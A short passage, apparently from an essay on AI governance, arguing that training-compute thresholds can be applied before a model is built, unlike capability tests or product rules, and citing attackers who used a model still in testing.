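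These lines can also be applied at different times. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but testers need a finished model to measure its abilities, and nobody can check what a product is allowed to do until it has been designed. This early availability is a considerable advantage of using compute, even though compute is a crude measure. Most of the Hugging Face attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI was still testing, so a rule that took effect only with sales to consumers would have come too late.
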